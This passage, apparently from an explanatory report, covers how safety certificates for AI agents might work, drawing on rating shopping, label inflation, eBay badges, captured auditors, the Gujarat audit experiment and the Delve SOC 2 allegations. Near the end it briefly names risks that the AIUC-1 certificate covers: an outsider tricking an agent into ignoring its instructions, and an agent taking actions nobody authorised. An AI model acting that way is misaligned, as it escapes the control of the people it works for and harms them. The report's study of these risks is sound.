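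If sellers had to register each test before seeing the result, buyers would know how many ratings a seller had taken and could correct for it. But a developer could still test five equally good versions in private and register only the winner. This doesn't help if the official test uses new questions, because luck on the old ones doesn't carry over. If the errors in the private and official tests have a correlation of 0.5, though, the official score is still 0.58 standard deviations too high on average. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers for the number of versions and a record showing that they settled the list before getting any feedback. They warn that a declared number is weak evidence by itself.

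Publishing every result works better than registration alone, because the average of five ratings is much more accurate than the best of five, even after correction. But the rater has to do the publishing. In 2008 the three big credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers of structured products before rating them, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues show that this removes the reward for a flattering report but doesn't prevent shopping, since an issuer can still arrange for an agency not to publish a bad rating. They recommend automatic disclosure as well, and note that informal conversations could still give issuers a preview.

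Publishing every result helps less when the results belong to different versions, because buyers can learn little about the version on sale from the average score of 27 versions. The simplest solution is to retest the winning version on new questions and publish that score, which has no selection bias.

A seller that is assigned a rater gets only one rating, provided it can't reject the result and ask for another rater. It also can't seek out the most lenient rater, which an experiment with randomly assigned factory auditors in India set out to prevent. The score is less accurate, however, because a single rating keeps its full random error. Assigning two raters and publishing both results would reduce that error by about 30%. Assignment must also apply to the version on sale, because a developer that can send 27 versions to 27 assigned raters and release the one with the best score can shop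 for a rating as much as before.

Charging the earlier $5 fee for every attempt may be enough for a strict pass-fail certificate. Even one attempt would still not be worthwhile for a risky seller, but a safe seller that failed would pay to try again.

Independent testers can also rate agents without being asked, as Moody's and S&P do with corporate bonds. A seller can't suppress a result that it didn't commission. To rate an agent on public sale, a tester needs little more than money for access and a licence that allows it to publish. Sellers could still shop for a favourable rating where raters need their cooperation, such as in an audit of internal safety procedures.

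## How labels lose meaning as standards slip and badges multiply

Even if every seller takes the same test and publishes the result, a label can lose its meaning over time, which is called label inflation. A certifier may set a low standard to sell more certificates, sellers may do just enough to pass, or so many labels may compete that buyers can't tell which ones have strict standards.

### A low bar sells more certificates

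Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only that sellers met a minimum standard, and setting that standard so low that almost all of them meet it. Suppose agents are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally common. Sellers know what their own agent is worth, but buyers see only whether it has a certificate.

| Agents must be worth at least | Certified sellers out of 100 | Average worth, certified | Average worth, uncertified | Highest fee sellers will pay | Certifier's revenue |
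|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | $90 | $40 | $50 | $1,000 |
| $50 | 50 | $75 | $25 | $50 | $2,500 |
| $20 | 80 | $60 | $10 | $50 | $4,000 |
| Just above $0 | Almost 100 | $50 | $0 | $50 | Almost $5,000 |

Lowering the standard makes a certificate less impressive but makes lacking one more damaging. With values spread this evenly, the two effects cancel out and the fee stays at $50, so the certifier earns more by certifying more sellers. At the lowest standard, buyers pay $50 for a certified agent, the same price they would pay for any agent if the certifier didn't exist. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) explains that sellers pay a lot for such a certificate because buyers would otherwise think their products were extremely bad.

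The result may not hold when certifiers compete, since Lizzeri also found that competition can lead them to reveal everything. The model assumes that sellers can't improve their products, so it leaves out the harm a low bar does by giving them no reason to improve. It also assumes that sellers know exactly how good their products are. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) describes a result by Ali and others showing that when sellers don't know this, the most profitable certificate can have a continuous range of noisy scores.

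Grades can inflate even when the inspector has nothing to sell. In a 2012 study of restaurant inspections, the legal scholar Daniel Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade was almost useless for choosing between them. Ho and two co-authors later disputed Jin and Leslie's finding that hygiene grades reduced hospital admissions in Los Angeles. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades, and admissions fell similarly in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. This considerably weakens the earlier evidence that the grades made food safer.

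### Sellers who stop at the cutoff

A pass-fail label rewards sellers for reaching the pass mark but not for exceeding it. Sébastien Houde found that American refrigerator models cluster at the efficiency required for Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-saving products. This could mean that weaker products improved, better ones got worse, or both.

Data from eBay, which changed the criteria for its Top Rated Seller badge in 2016, help to separate these explanations. Under the old rules, no more than 2% of a seller's orders could have a defect, such as negative feedback, a low rating or a complaint. eBay thought this punished sellers for things they couldn't control, such as a courier's delay. The new rules counted only cancellations by the seller and complaints that eBay had to settle against the seller, and limited these to 0.5% of orders. They also required sellers to keep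 late deliveries, as measured by tracking data, to 5% or less.

*Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) followed about 381,000 sellers through the change. It compared sellers that had fallen just short of the new standard, delivering 5% to 6% of orders late, with those that had delivered 4% to 5% late. The first group improved by 0.46 percentage points relative to the second after the announcement, and by a further 0.31 points once the rules took effect. Sellers that had been comfortably within the limits let their performance slip closer to those limits. Some of this convergence would probably have happened anyway, because sellers tend to return to their normal performance after an unusually good or bad year.

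Hui and colleagues saw no systematic change in how often buyers reported missing or misdescribed items, or in the share of positive feedback, which suggests that sellers didn't neglect what eBay had stopped counting. Sellers still had reason to care about these things, because buyers could see their feedback. Someone selling an AI agent may have less reason to prevent harms that the agent's certificate doesn't cover, especially if the victims are strangers who never leave a review.

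The new measures were easier for sellers to control, but they didn't always reflect what buyers cared about. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2025), the published version of the study, found that buyers valued the badge more in markets where eBay's administrative data agreed more closely with buyers' reports. Buyers in those markets were also more likely to buy on eBay again.

Fewer than 1% of buyers ever opened the profile page that showed a seller's detailed ratings, according to a study by Nosko and Tadelis that Hui and colleagues cite. In an interview for Sifat and Alam's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, the researchers concluded that extra information may have little effect unless the platform builds it into the badge. A detailed report attached to a safety certificate could likewise go unread, at least by individual customers.

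### Labels with unknown standards

If buyers don't know how strict a label is, they have to judge the label and the seller together. Suppose a label is equally likely to be strict (only safe sellers can get it) or lax (any seller can), and every seller that qualifies displays it.

| Chance the seller is safe, before the label | After a label of unknown strictness | After a label known to be strict | Chance the label is strict, given that this seller has it |
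|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 100% | 44% |
| 20% | 33% | 100% | 17% |

A safe seller with a bad reputation has the most to gain from proving it is safe, but it gains much less from this label than from a strict one. Buyers who see the label on such a seller mostly conclude that the label is easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him.

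One seller's use of a label can also affect its value to another. If buyers have already seen the label on the seller with the 20% reputation, it raises their confidence in the seller with the 80% reputation to 83% instead of 89%. A good seller may then decide that the label isn't worth the fee. In the model of Harbaugh and colleagues, disreputable firms have reason to copy the labels of reputable firms, which have reason to avoid labels that disreputable firms use. An earlier draft, *Uncertain Certification Standards* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2008), suggests that this is why new labels often recruit well-regarded firms first.

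Having more labels can make the problem worse. When Harbaugh and colleagues wrote, one website tracked 363 environmental labels, including more than 100 for food. If buyers can't tell strict labels from easy ones, any label shows only that a seller met the easiest standard. The figures in the table come from the model's formulas, with quality and the labels' standards both spread evenly between 0 and 100 and each qualifying seller displaying one label.

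| Number of labels | Sellers that qualify for at least one | Average quality with a label | Average quality without one | Buyers' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 63 | 25 | 38% |
| 4 | 80% | 58 | 17 | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 54 | 8 | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 52 | 3 | 9% |

The last column gives the reduction in the variance of quality. A single label with a known standard would remove 50% of it on average. In this example, a second label helps slightly, but each one after that makes the whole set less informative. With n labels, the share of variance removed is 3n/(n + 2)², which approaches zero as n grows.

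Having many labels also makes it harder to predict whether sellers will use them at all. Suppose getting a label costs a seller as much as it would gain from 10 extra points of perceived quality. With one label, every qualifying seller gets it, because even an unexpected label raises buyers' estimate of quality from 50 to 67. With ten labels, an unexpected one raises the estimate only to 54, so no seller has a reason to get one if the others have none. But if buyers expect labels, they estimate the quality of a seller without one at 8, so every qualifying seller gets one.

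Buyers can learn more if they expect every seller who qualifies for a particular label to use it. Harbaugh and colleagues show that this can work even if buyers don't know how strict the label is. Campaigns that tell people to look for a certain label can create this expectation. *Sustainability and Competition on Amazon*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, reports that Amazon instead combined various green certificates into one Climate Pledge Friendly badge. A combined badge gives shoppers fewer symbols to interpret, but it can hide differences between the standards behind it.

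The model assumes that sellers can't change their quality and that buyers can't look up the standards. Harbaugh and colleagues think it fits consumer markets better than sales to businesses, which have strong reasons to find out what a standard requires.

### When eBay raised its bar

Until September 2009, eBay gave a "Powerseller" badge to sellers with enough sales and good ratings. The Top Rated Seller badge replaced it and added strict limits on very low ratings and on disputes with buyers. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%, then gradually recovered some of the loss.

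In theory, a higher bar raises the average quality of sellers both with and without badges, because the sellers that lose their badge are worse than those that keep it but better than those that never had one. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Raising the Bar* by comparing about 400 product categories. The share of existing badges that the new rules would have removed ranged from 10% or less in some categories to about 50% in others.

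| Sellers | Change in price relative to the same product's average, over three months |
|---|---|
| Kept a badge | About +5.4% |
| Never had a badge | About +2.7% |
| Lost their badge | About −0.6% |

*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version, found a larger loss for sellers whose badge disappeared. Their prices fell by 5.2% relative to those of sellers that had never had a badge, and their market share fell by 16%, though that estimate is imprecise. Sellers with the new badge also got a discount on eBay's commission and a better position in search results, so their gains didn't come only from a more meaningful badge.

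In categories where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more, about 1.2% more new sellers arrived in the first three months, or 3% more using another measure of how much the change affected each category. The increase in entry disappeared after six months, but the new sellers' higher average quality persisted. The theory predicts that more very good and very bad sellers will enter, and fewer in the middle. The best fifth of new sellers did become significantly better, but the changes among the worst were too small to distinguish from chance.

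Most existing sellers didn't improve their service, with the clear exception of a group that lost the badge and won it back within three months. The researchers conclude that much of the improvement among new sellers came from which sellers chose to enter, not from greater effort. They also make a rough estimate that buyers gained about 2% on average, based on the gap between what auction winners were willing to pay and what they paid, though the gains varied widely between categories.

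The rise in prices for eBay sellers without a badge is worrying for a safety label. A higher bar pushes moderately safe agents into the uncertified group, which makes the riskiest agents there look better and helps them charge more. The harm on eBay was probably limited to some bad service, but with AI agents it could extend to strangers.

### The cost to new and small sellers

A demanding label can also exclude good sellers that are too small to prove their quality. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with sellers that do everything right but still receive some unfair complaints. Suppose 1% of buyers complain and the limit is the old 2%. A seller with 2,000 orders will almost always pass. A seller with 20 orders has an 18% chance of failing, because a single complaint raises its complaint rate to 5%.

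Higher safety standards require even longer records. A seller needs about 300 test tasks without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its agent has accidents in less than 1% of tasks. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each task costs $10 to run and check, the two tests cost $3,000 and $30,000. In the earlier worked example with a perfect label, a safe seller earned a $30 premium and spent $15 on safety, leaving $15 per contract. At that rate, it would need 200 contracts to pay for the easier test and 2,000 for the harder one.

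After the 2016 change, eBay sales also became more concentrated among large sellers in categories where buyers complained more, relative to other categories. In their interview with Sifat and Alam, the researchers suggested certifying individual listings, so a small seller without a long sales history could earn a badge for one product. For AI, a certifier could certify one agent for one kind of task instead of the whole company.

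Another option is to add an easier tier. In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023) used a field experiment on a large e-commerce site to study the number of certification tiers, and found that an intermediate tier helped good new sellers that had not yet had time to build a reputation.

### How high a bar, and how many grades

A stricter standard prevents more harm for each seller that meets it, but fewer sellers will try to meet it. Suppose a risky agent causes an average loss of $40 per contract. A moderate standard prevents $20 of that loss, and a strict one prevents $30. The cost of compliance is spread evenly across sellers, from $0 to $40 for the moderate standard and from $0 to $100 for the strict one, and sellers with low costs for one also have low costs for the other. The tests make no errors, so buyers pay a premium equal to the loss prevented.

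| Labels available | Sellers meeting only the moderate standard | Sellers meeting the strict standard | Average loss prevented per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate only | 50% | 0% | $10.00 |
| Strict only | 0% | 30% | $9.00 |
| Both | 33% | 17% | $11.67 |

With one label, the moderate standard does better. If the highest cost of meeting the strict standard were $80 instead of $100, a strict label would do better, preventing $11.25. The best standard therefore depends on how quickly costs rise for sellers who are undecided about taking part. In the American Economic Association article *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), Hui similarly explains that lowering a standard sometimes makes sense because a ride-sharing service, for example, needs plenty of competent drivers more than a few superb ones.

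Two grades work better than either single label here because sellers that can be very safe at low cost have a reason to be, and the others have a target they can reach. But buyers have to understand each grade that is added, and sellers may stop just above each cutoff.

A more detailed certificate can leave buyers knowing less if its price deters sellers from getting tested. Asseyer and Weksler study sellers that don't know their own quality before the test, which may be realistic for AI agents. Buyers can't tell an untested seller from one that is hiding a bad result. In the earlier example, the four agents are worth $900, $700, $500 and $300 and cost an average of $495 to supply. Here, each seller is assumed to be equally likely to have any of them.

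According to the model, a certifier that reports an agent's exact worth would charge about $154. Only 68% of sellers would buy the certificate, and those that turned out to have the worst agent would hide the result. A simpler certificate that only separates the best agent from the other three would sell for $100, and every seller would buy it. It would remove 60% of buyers' uncertainty, compared with 48% for the detailed one. But the certifier would prefer to sell the detailed certificate because it brings in slightly more money and requires fewer tests. A regulator that wants buyers to be well informed therefore has a reason to set the grades itself.

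These results support using two or three grades for a safety label. Energy Star already has three possible outcomes, because the best certified products can also earn a "Most Efficient" distinction.

### When to raise the bar

A certifier shouldn't raise its standard just because nearly every seller passes, since the label may have succeeded in getting sellers to make their agents safer. To find out, the certifier can retest a sample of certified agents against the original standard. If many fail, it needs to enforce that standard before setting a higher one. If they pass, it should raise the standard only if the extra safety is worth more than it costs.

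Advance notice gives sellers time to adapt. eBay announced its 2016 rule change about five months before it took effect, and sellers that improved made their largest gains in the first month after the announcement. The certifier should also print the year of the standard on the label. Otherwise, buyers won't know whether a seller passed the old test or the new one, and may trust both certificates less.

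Adding a stricter grade above the existing one is often safer than replacing it, because moderately safe sellers can keep their label. Without it, they would join the uncertified group and make its riskiest members look better. If the lower grade becomes too easy to be useful, the certifier can retire it once most sellers have had a fair chance to reach the higher one.

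## Certifiers paid by the firms they judge

Rating shopping can mislead buyers even when every rater is honest. A certifier can also be dishonest, usually because the seller it judges chooses and pays it. Economists call a certifier captured when it serves the interests of the firms it judges. Capture can happen without a bribe, because an auditor that fails a client may lose next year's fee to a more lenient rival.

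### When honesty pays

A certifier that passes a risky seller keeps the client but endangers its own good name. Let V be the present value of all the profit the certifier expects to earn, v the part that comes from this client, and b any extra payment the client offers for a pass. Suppose a failed client leaves, buyers discover a false pass with probability q, and discovery ends the certifier's business. Honesty then pays if:

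q × V > v + b

Suppose a certifier has 100 clients and earns $1,000 a year in profit from each. At a discount rate of 10%, each client is worth $10,000 and the whole business is worth $1 million. If a client offers nothing beyond its future fees, the certifier should stay honest as long as more than 1% of false passes are exposed.

A client may offer the certifier more. In the earlier worked example, the label earned a premium of $24 per contract under the strict test, so a risky seller with 1,000 contracts a year would pay up to $24,000 for a year with an undeserved label. The table shows how likely discovery must be to keep the certifier honest.

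| | Certifier with 100 clients | Certifier with 10 clients |
|---|---|---|
| A failed client leaves | 1% | 10% |
| The client also offers $24,000 for a pass | 3.4% | 34% |
| The same offer, with twice the profit per client | 2.2% | 22% |

Roland Strausz showed in 2005 that honest certification can require a price higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, because the certifier must have enough future profit at risk to deter it from selling a false pass. He also found that honest certification tends towards a single certifier. If ten certifiers share the market, each has less to lose from a scandal, while a false pass is worth as much to the client as before. Becker and Milbourn suspected a similar effect when Fitch took business from the older credit rating agencies.

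However, a large certifier can profit from selling passes when many of its clients are about to fail at once. If 40 of its 100 clients are about to fail and each offers $24,000 for a pass, it can collect $960,000. Failing them all would leave it with a business worth $600,000, so it would do better to sell the passes even if it were certain to be caught.

Martin Pollrich and Lilo Wagner argued in 2016 that a less detailed certificate can make it easier for a certifier to stay honest. In the earlier example, agents are worth between $0 and $100 to buyers. If the certifier reports exact values, the seller of the worst agent would pay up to $100 to have it falsely reported as the best. If the certificate shows only whether an agent is worth at least $50, a false pass is worth only $50 to that seller. A certifier that could resist the smaller bribe but not the larger one is therefore believable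 only if it issues the simpler certificate, which tells buyers less about each agent.

For AI agents, the chance of discovery may be the hardest part of the condition to satisfy. Serious accidents are rare even with risky agents, and one accident doesn't prove that the certifier was dishonest.

### Competition to be lenient

In car emissions testing, the customer wants a pass and strangers bear the harm. In a 2013 paper, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and two colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car.

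Rules restricted what the stations could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to compete. The comparison isn't an experiment, so areas with many stations may differ in other ways. But stations lost customers who failed, which fits the theory well, since customers can easily take next year's test elsewhere when several stations are nearby.

Competition between certifiers should work better if buyers can tell which certifiers are strict, because sellers then gain more from passing a strict test. Drivers gain nothing from a stricter emissions test, because any pass keeps the car on the road. If customers ask only whether an AI agent has a certificate, its seller has the same reason to look for an easy test.

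### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman, who served on the advisory board of a company called SiteAdvisor, used its ratings to test whether the seal was informative. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

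Among about half a million popular websites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal (0.38% compared with 0.17%). TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, but the difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or email forms.

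These figures don't prove that TRUSTe broke its rules. TRUSTe required sites to disclose how they used personal data, but didn't limit their software downloads or how many emails they sent. One member, Maxmoolah, sent a test address 485 emails a week, and its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies. The poor results could reflect low standards and the kind of site that wanted a seal, as well as capture.

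TRUSTe's handling of complaints is stronger evidence of capture. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and none led it to require a change from a member, inspect a site or revoke a seal. If each complaint had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of deserving action, the chance that none of them did would be about 3%. In its first ten years, TRUSTe revoked only two certificates.

In at least one case, TRUSTe missed a clear breach it was supposed to prevent. It investigated Gratis Internet in 2004 after users complained, and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users after promising in its privacy policy not to.

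The US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks of its members between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it checked them every year. In 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges, less than $200 per missed check.

Edelman found better results for BBBOnline, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau. Of its 287 members in the sample, 3 were untrustworthy, or about 1%. If members had been no better than other sites, a result this good would have occurred by chance about 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or email forms, Edelman's estimate was that members were less trustworthy than non-members, though that difference could also be due to chance.

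BBBOnline also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but it was stricter than TRUSTe, so taking such fees doesn't necessarily make a certifier as lax as TRUSTe. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own statements. But the stricter process was slow. BBBOnline had issued just 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

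### Why a worthless seal can survive

If visitors knew that a seal was uninformative, they would ignore it and websites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal can survive if some visitors trust it anyway, or if they are slow to learn that its standards have fallen. It has to persuade only a few visitors to be worth its price. If a website has 100,000 visitors a year and earns $20 from each sale, a $7,999 seal pays for itself if it persuades one visitor in 250 to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have.

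Websites can measure this benefit by showing the seal to some visitors and hiding it from others, but visitors have no equally easy way to check whether the seal protects them. Hundreds of companies renewed their TRUSTe membership every year, which suggests that they found it profitable, but the renewals don't show whether members deserved visitors' trust.

The slow-learning explanation predicts that a certifier's early members will be good and that later ones will exploit the reputation those members built. TRUSTe's record fits this prediction. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge former members by how their websites behaved later, so the trend is reliable only if the sites didn't change much.

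He proposes making certifiers liable for negligent certificates and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would increase what a certifier loses if buyers discover a false pass, and published complaints would make discovery more likely. In the earlier example, a certifier with 10 clients and a 10% chance of discovery would turn down the $24,000 if it also faced damages of more than $240,000. But its business is worth only $100,000, so liability would deter it only if it had enough insurance or other assets to pay.

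### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence that paying certifiers differently can make them honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system on 473 factories over two years.

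Under the old system, factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm for inaccurate reports.

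The researchers randomly chose about half the factories for a reformed system that had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later. The study calls these repeat visits backchecks.
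- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked factories under the old system, without telling their auditors that this might happen. They could then compare what auditors reported with what independent engineers found at the same factories.

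| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The figures also allow a rough estimate of the false-pass rate, which studies of price premiums usually lack. Backchecks under the old system found that 44% of readings broke the limit. Auditors had passed about two-thirds of these, compared with about one in seven of the readings that broke the limit under the reform. In the earlier example, safety stopped being profitable once the false-pass rate reached about 20%, so an improvement of this size could decide whether a label rewards safe sellers.

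Auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for particulates (fine specks of soot and dust) were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of backchecks were in that range, and 59% were above the limit. The auditors apparently chose numbers that passed without looking suspiciously good. The reform reduced the share of auditors' readings in that range to 39%, but only 14% of backchecks fell there, so some auditors were still making up results.

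In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these same firms reported more violations at factories under the reform. The increase therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones. For AI certification, this suggests that how a certifier is chosen and paid can matter more than which certifier it is.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reform. Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by noting that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which gave factories just over the limit less reason to change.

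The average improvement depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the improvement shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same factories had records of serious violations.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of its four parts, because every factory under the reform got all of them. Accuracy pay may have helped by itself. The pollution auditors reported at these factories had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. But the researchers didn't assign this change at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

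In theory, the parts reinforce each other. Random assignment removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but a factory could still bribe its auditor. Backchecks make a bribe riskier, though an auditor that depended on factories for work would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The higher fee pays for proper measurements and gives the auditor more to lose.

In the earlier example, a certifier with 10 clients would refuse the $24,000 only if the chance of discovery was at least 34%. If an outside body assigns its clients, a failed client can't leave, and the figure falls to 24%. Also doubling the certifier's profit per client lowers it to 12%. Backchecks that expose one false pass in five would then be enough, though they would have fallen short of the original 34%.

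Gujarat's regulator had powers that a voluntary certifier lacks. It could require a factory to accept the assigned auditor, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. Under the same reform, the seller of an AI agent could choose a different certificate unless its customers or the law required this one. The experiment also paid the auditors with money raised for the study, so it didn't test whether an industry would finance such a fund.

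In other respects, backchecks may be easier for software than for factories. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, so two honest testers can get different results. With an agent, a second tester can run the same version on the same tasks, and repeat them often enough to average out most of the chance variation. This requires the certifier to keep a copy of that version or the seller to provide one.

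### The allegations against Delve

In 2026, the American start-up Delve became the centre of a dispute over security audits. In a SOC 2 audit, a licensed accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data. Software companies often need a SOC 2 report before a large customer will buy from them, and such reports may also form part of a certificate for an AI agent. A Type I report covers the design of the protections on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months.

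Delve sold software that helped companies prepare for these audits, and let them choose auditors from its own network. It advertised that AI could make a company compliant within days. Investors had valued Delve at $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

An anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers disputed this in March. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and supplied made-up evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the post, audit firms then approved the reports with little or no checking. Much of the argument relies on draft reports that Delve had accidentally left publicly accessible.

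DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files, and 493 contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports contained the same test results and stated that the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers during the audit period. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own systems.

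Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports or fakes evidence. It says independent, licensed auditors test customers' protections and write the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It describes the board minutes and similar documents as templates for customers to correct, and says the reports overlap because they use standard lists of security measures.

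This explanation is plausible for the shared descriptions of security measures, but less so for the identical test results. Even if each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. But the leaked documents were drafts, and they can't show whether auditors later did their own tests and replaced the standard text. If auditors did, the drafts would show poor practice but not necessarily false final reports.

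Delve's founders still denied the central accusation in April, by which time the company had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts combined fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. He also conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by the Mexican university UDLAP. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free repeat audits and security tests.

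Inc. reports that several Delve customers, including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced moves to competing platforms. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, had also been certified through Delve. In March it said it would redo its certification with a rival platform, Vanta, and look for an independent auditor, according to TechInformed. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new audit was complete.

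Delve's reputation therefore suffered quickly once the accusations were public. But the accusations came from a leak and an unhappy customer, not from the buyers who relied on the reports. DeepDelver's account suggests this may be because many large customers reportedly never opened the company's SOC 2 report and only recorded that it had one. Others asked for the evidence behind the report, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't provide it. The account is anonymous and hard to verify, but it describes the mix of trusting and careful buyers that could keep a weak certificate profitable.

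### Who checks the auditors

A platform that sends many clients to one auditor can make capture worse, even if no single client is large enough to influence the auditor. In the earlier example, a certifier with 100 independent clients risked losing only 1% of its business by failing one of them. If a single platform supplies half of an auditor's clients and would take them all elsewhere after too many failures, the auditor earns more by being honest only if the chance of its dishonesty being discovered is above 50%.

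The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2 audits, has acknowledged a wider problem with such platforms. Carl Mayes, its vice president responsible for ethics and firm quality, says some audit firms rely on them too heavily instead of using their own judgement. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes the institute's response, which applies to all firms doing SOC 2 work and doesn't name Delve.

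The AICPA relies on peer review, in which accountants from one firm examine the work of another. In May 2026, it warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 audit is often not enough. If they find warning signs, such as audits completed unreasonably fast, they may need to compare about five audits from different partners with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or test procedures could mean that the auditor hasn't followed professional standards. The audit firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay outsiders to review its completed audits.

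Comparing reports should help, since a reviewer can't recognise copied text by reading one report. Any two reports would be enough to expose a firm that copied all of them, but if it copied only a quarter, a random sample of five would include at least two copies just 37% of the time. The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of these reviews in June 2026 to advise them on selecting audits, and it sends experts to check some of the reviewers' conclusions.

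New audit firms can work for a long time without review, because a firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it joins the programme, according to Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a security company's article. Delaware, for example, requires accounting firms that do this kind of work to enrol, and a customer checking an auditor's credentials could easily mistake enrolment for a good review result. Audit firms also usually choose and pay their own peer reviewers, which gives the reviewers the same conflict of interest as the auditors.

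*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) argues that SOC 2 has a more basic weakness, because the report can differ from what is happening inside a supplier's systems. Clarence Chio runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, and it may benefit if customers lose faith in SOC 2. But his point also applies to peer review, where the reviewer mostly reads the auditor's records. The engineers in Gujarat, by contrast, went back to the factory and measured the pollution again.

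A comparable backcheck for SOC 2 would repeat some of the auditor's tests at the audited company. DeepDelver alleges, for instance, that Delve approved the author's company under US health privacy rules even though several of its laptops had no disk encryption. An independent tester could check a random sample of laptops for encryption in an afternoon.

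## Certificates and audits for AI agents

AIUC-1, a certificate launched in 2025, covers the risks that an outsider tricks a company's AI agent into ignoring its instructions, or that the agent does things nobody authorised. A SOC 2 audit of the company's data protection doesn't test for either. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that created the certificate, presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and also sells insurance for the agents it certifies.

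### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The standard has more than 50 controls, which are measures a seller must have in place, under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. One requires logs of what the agent did, so that someone can investigate an incident, and another requires the seller to tell users they are dealing with an AI, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

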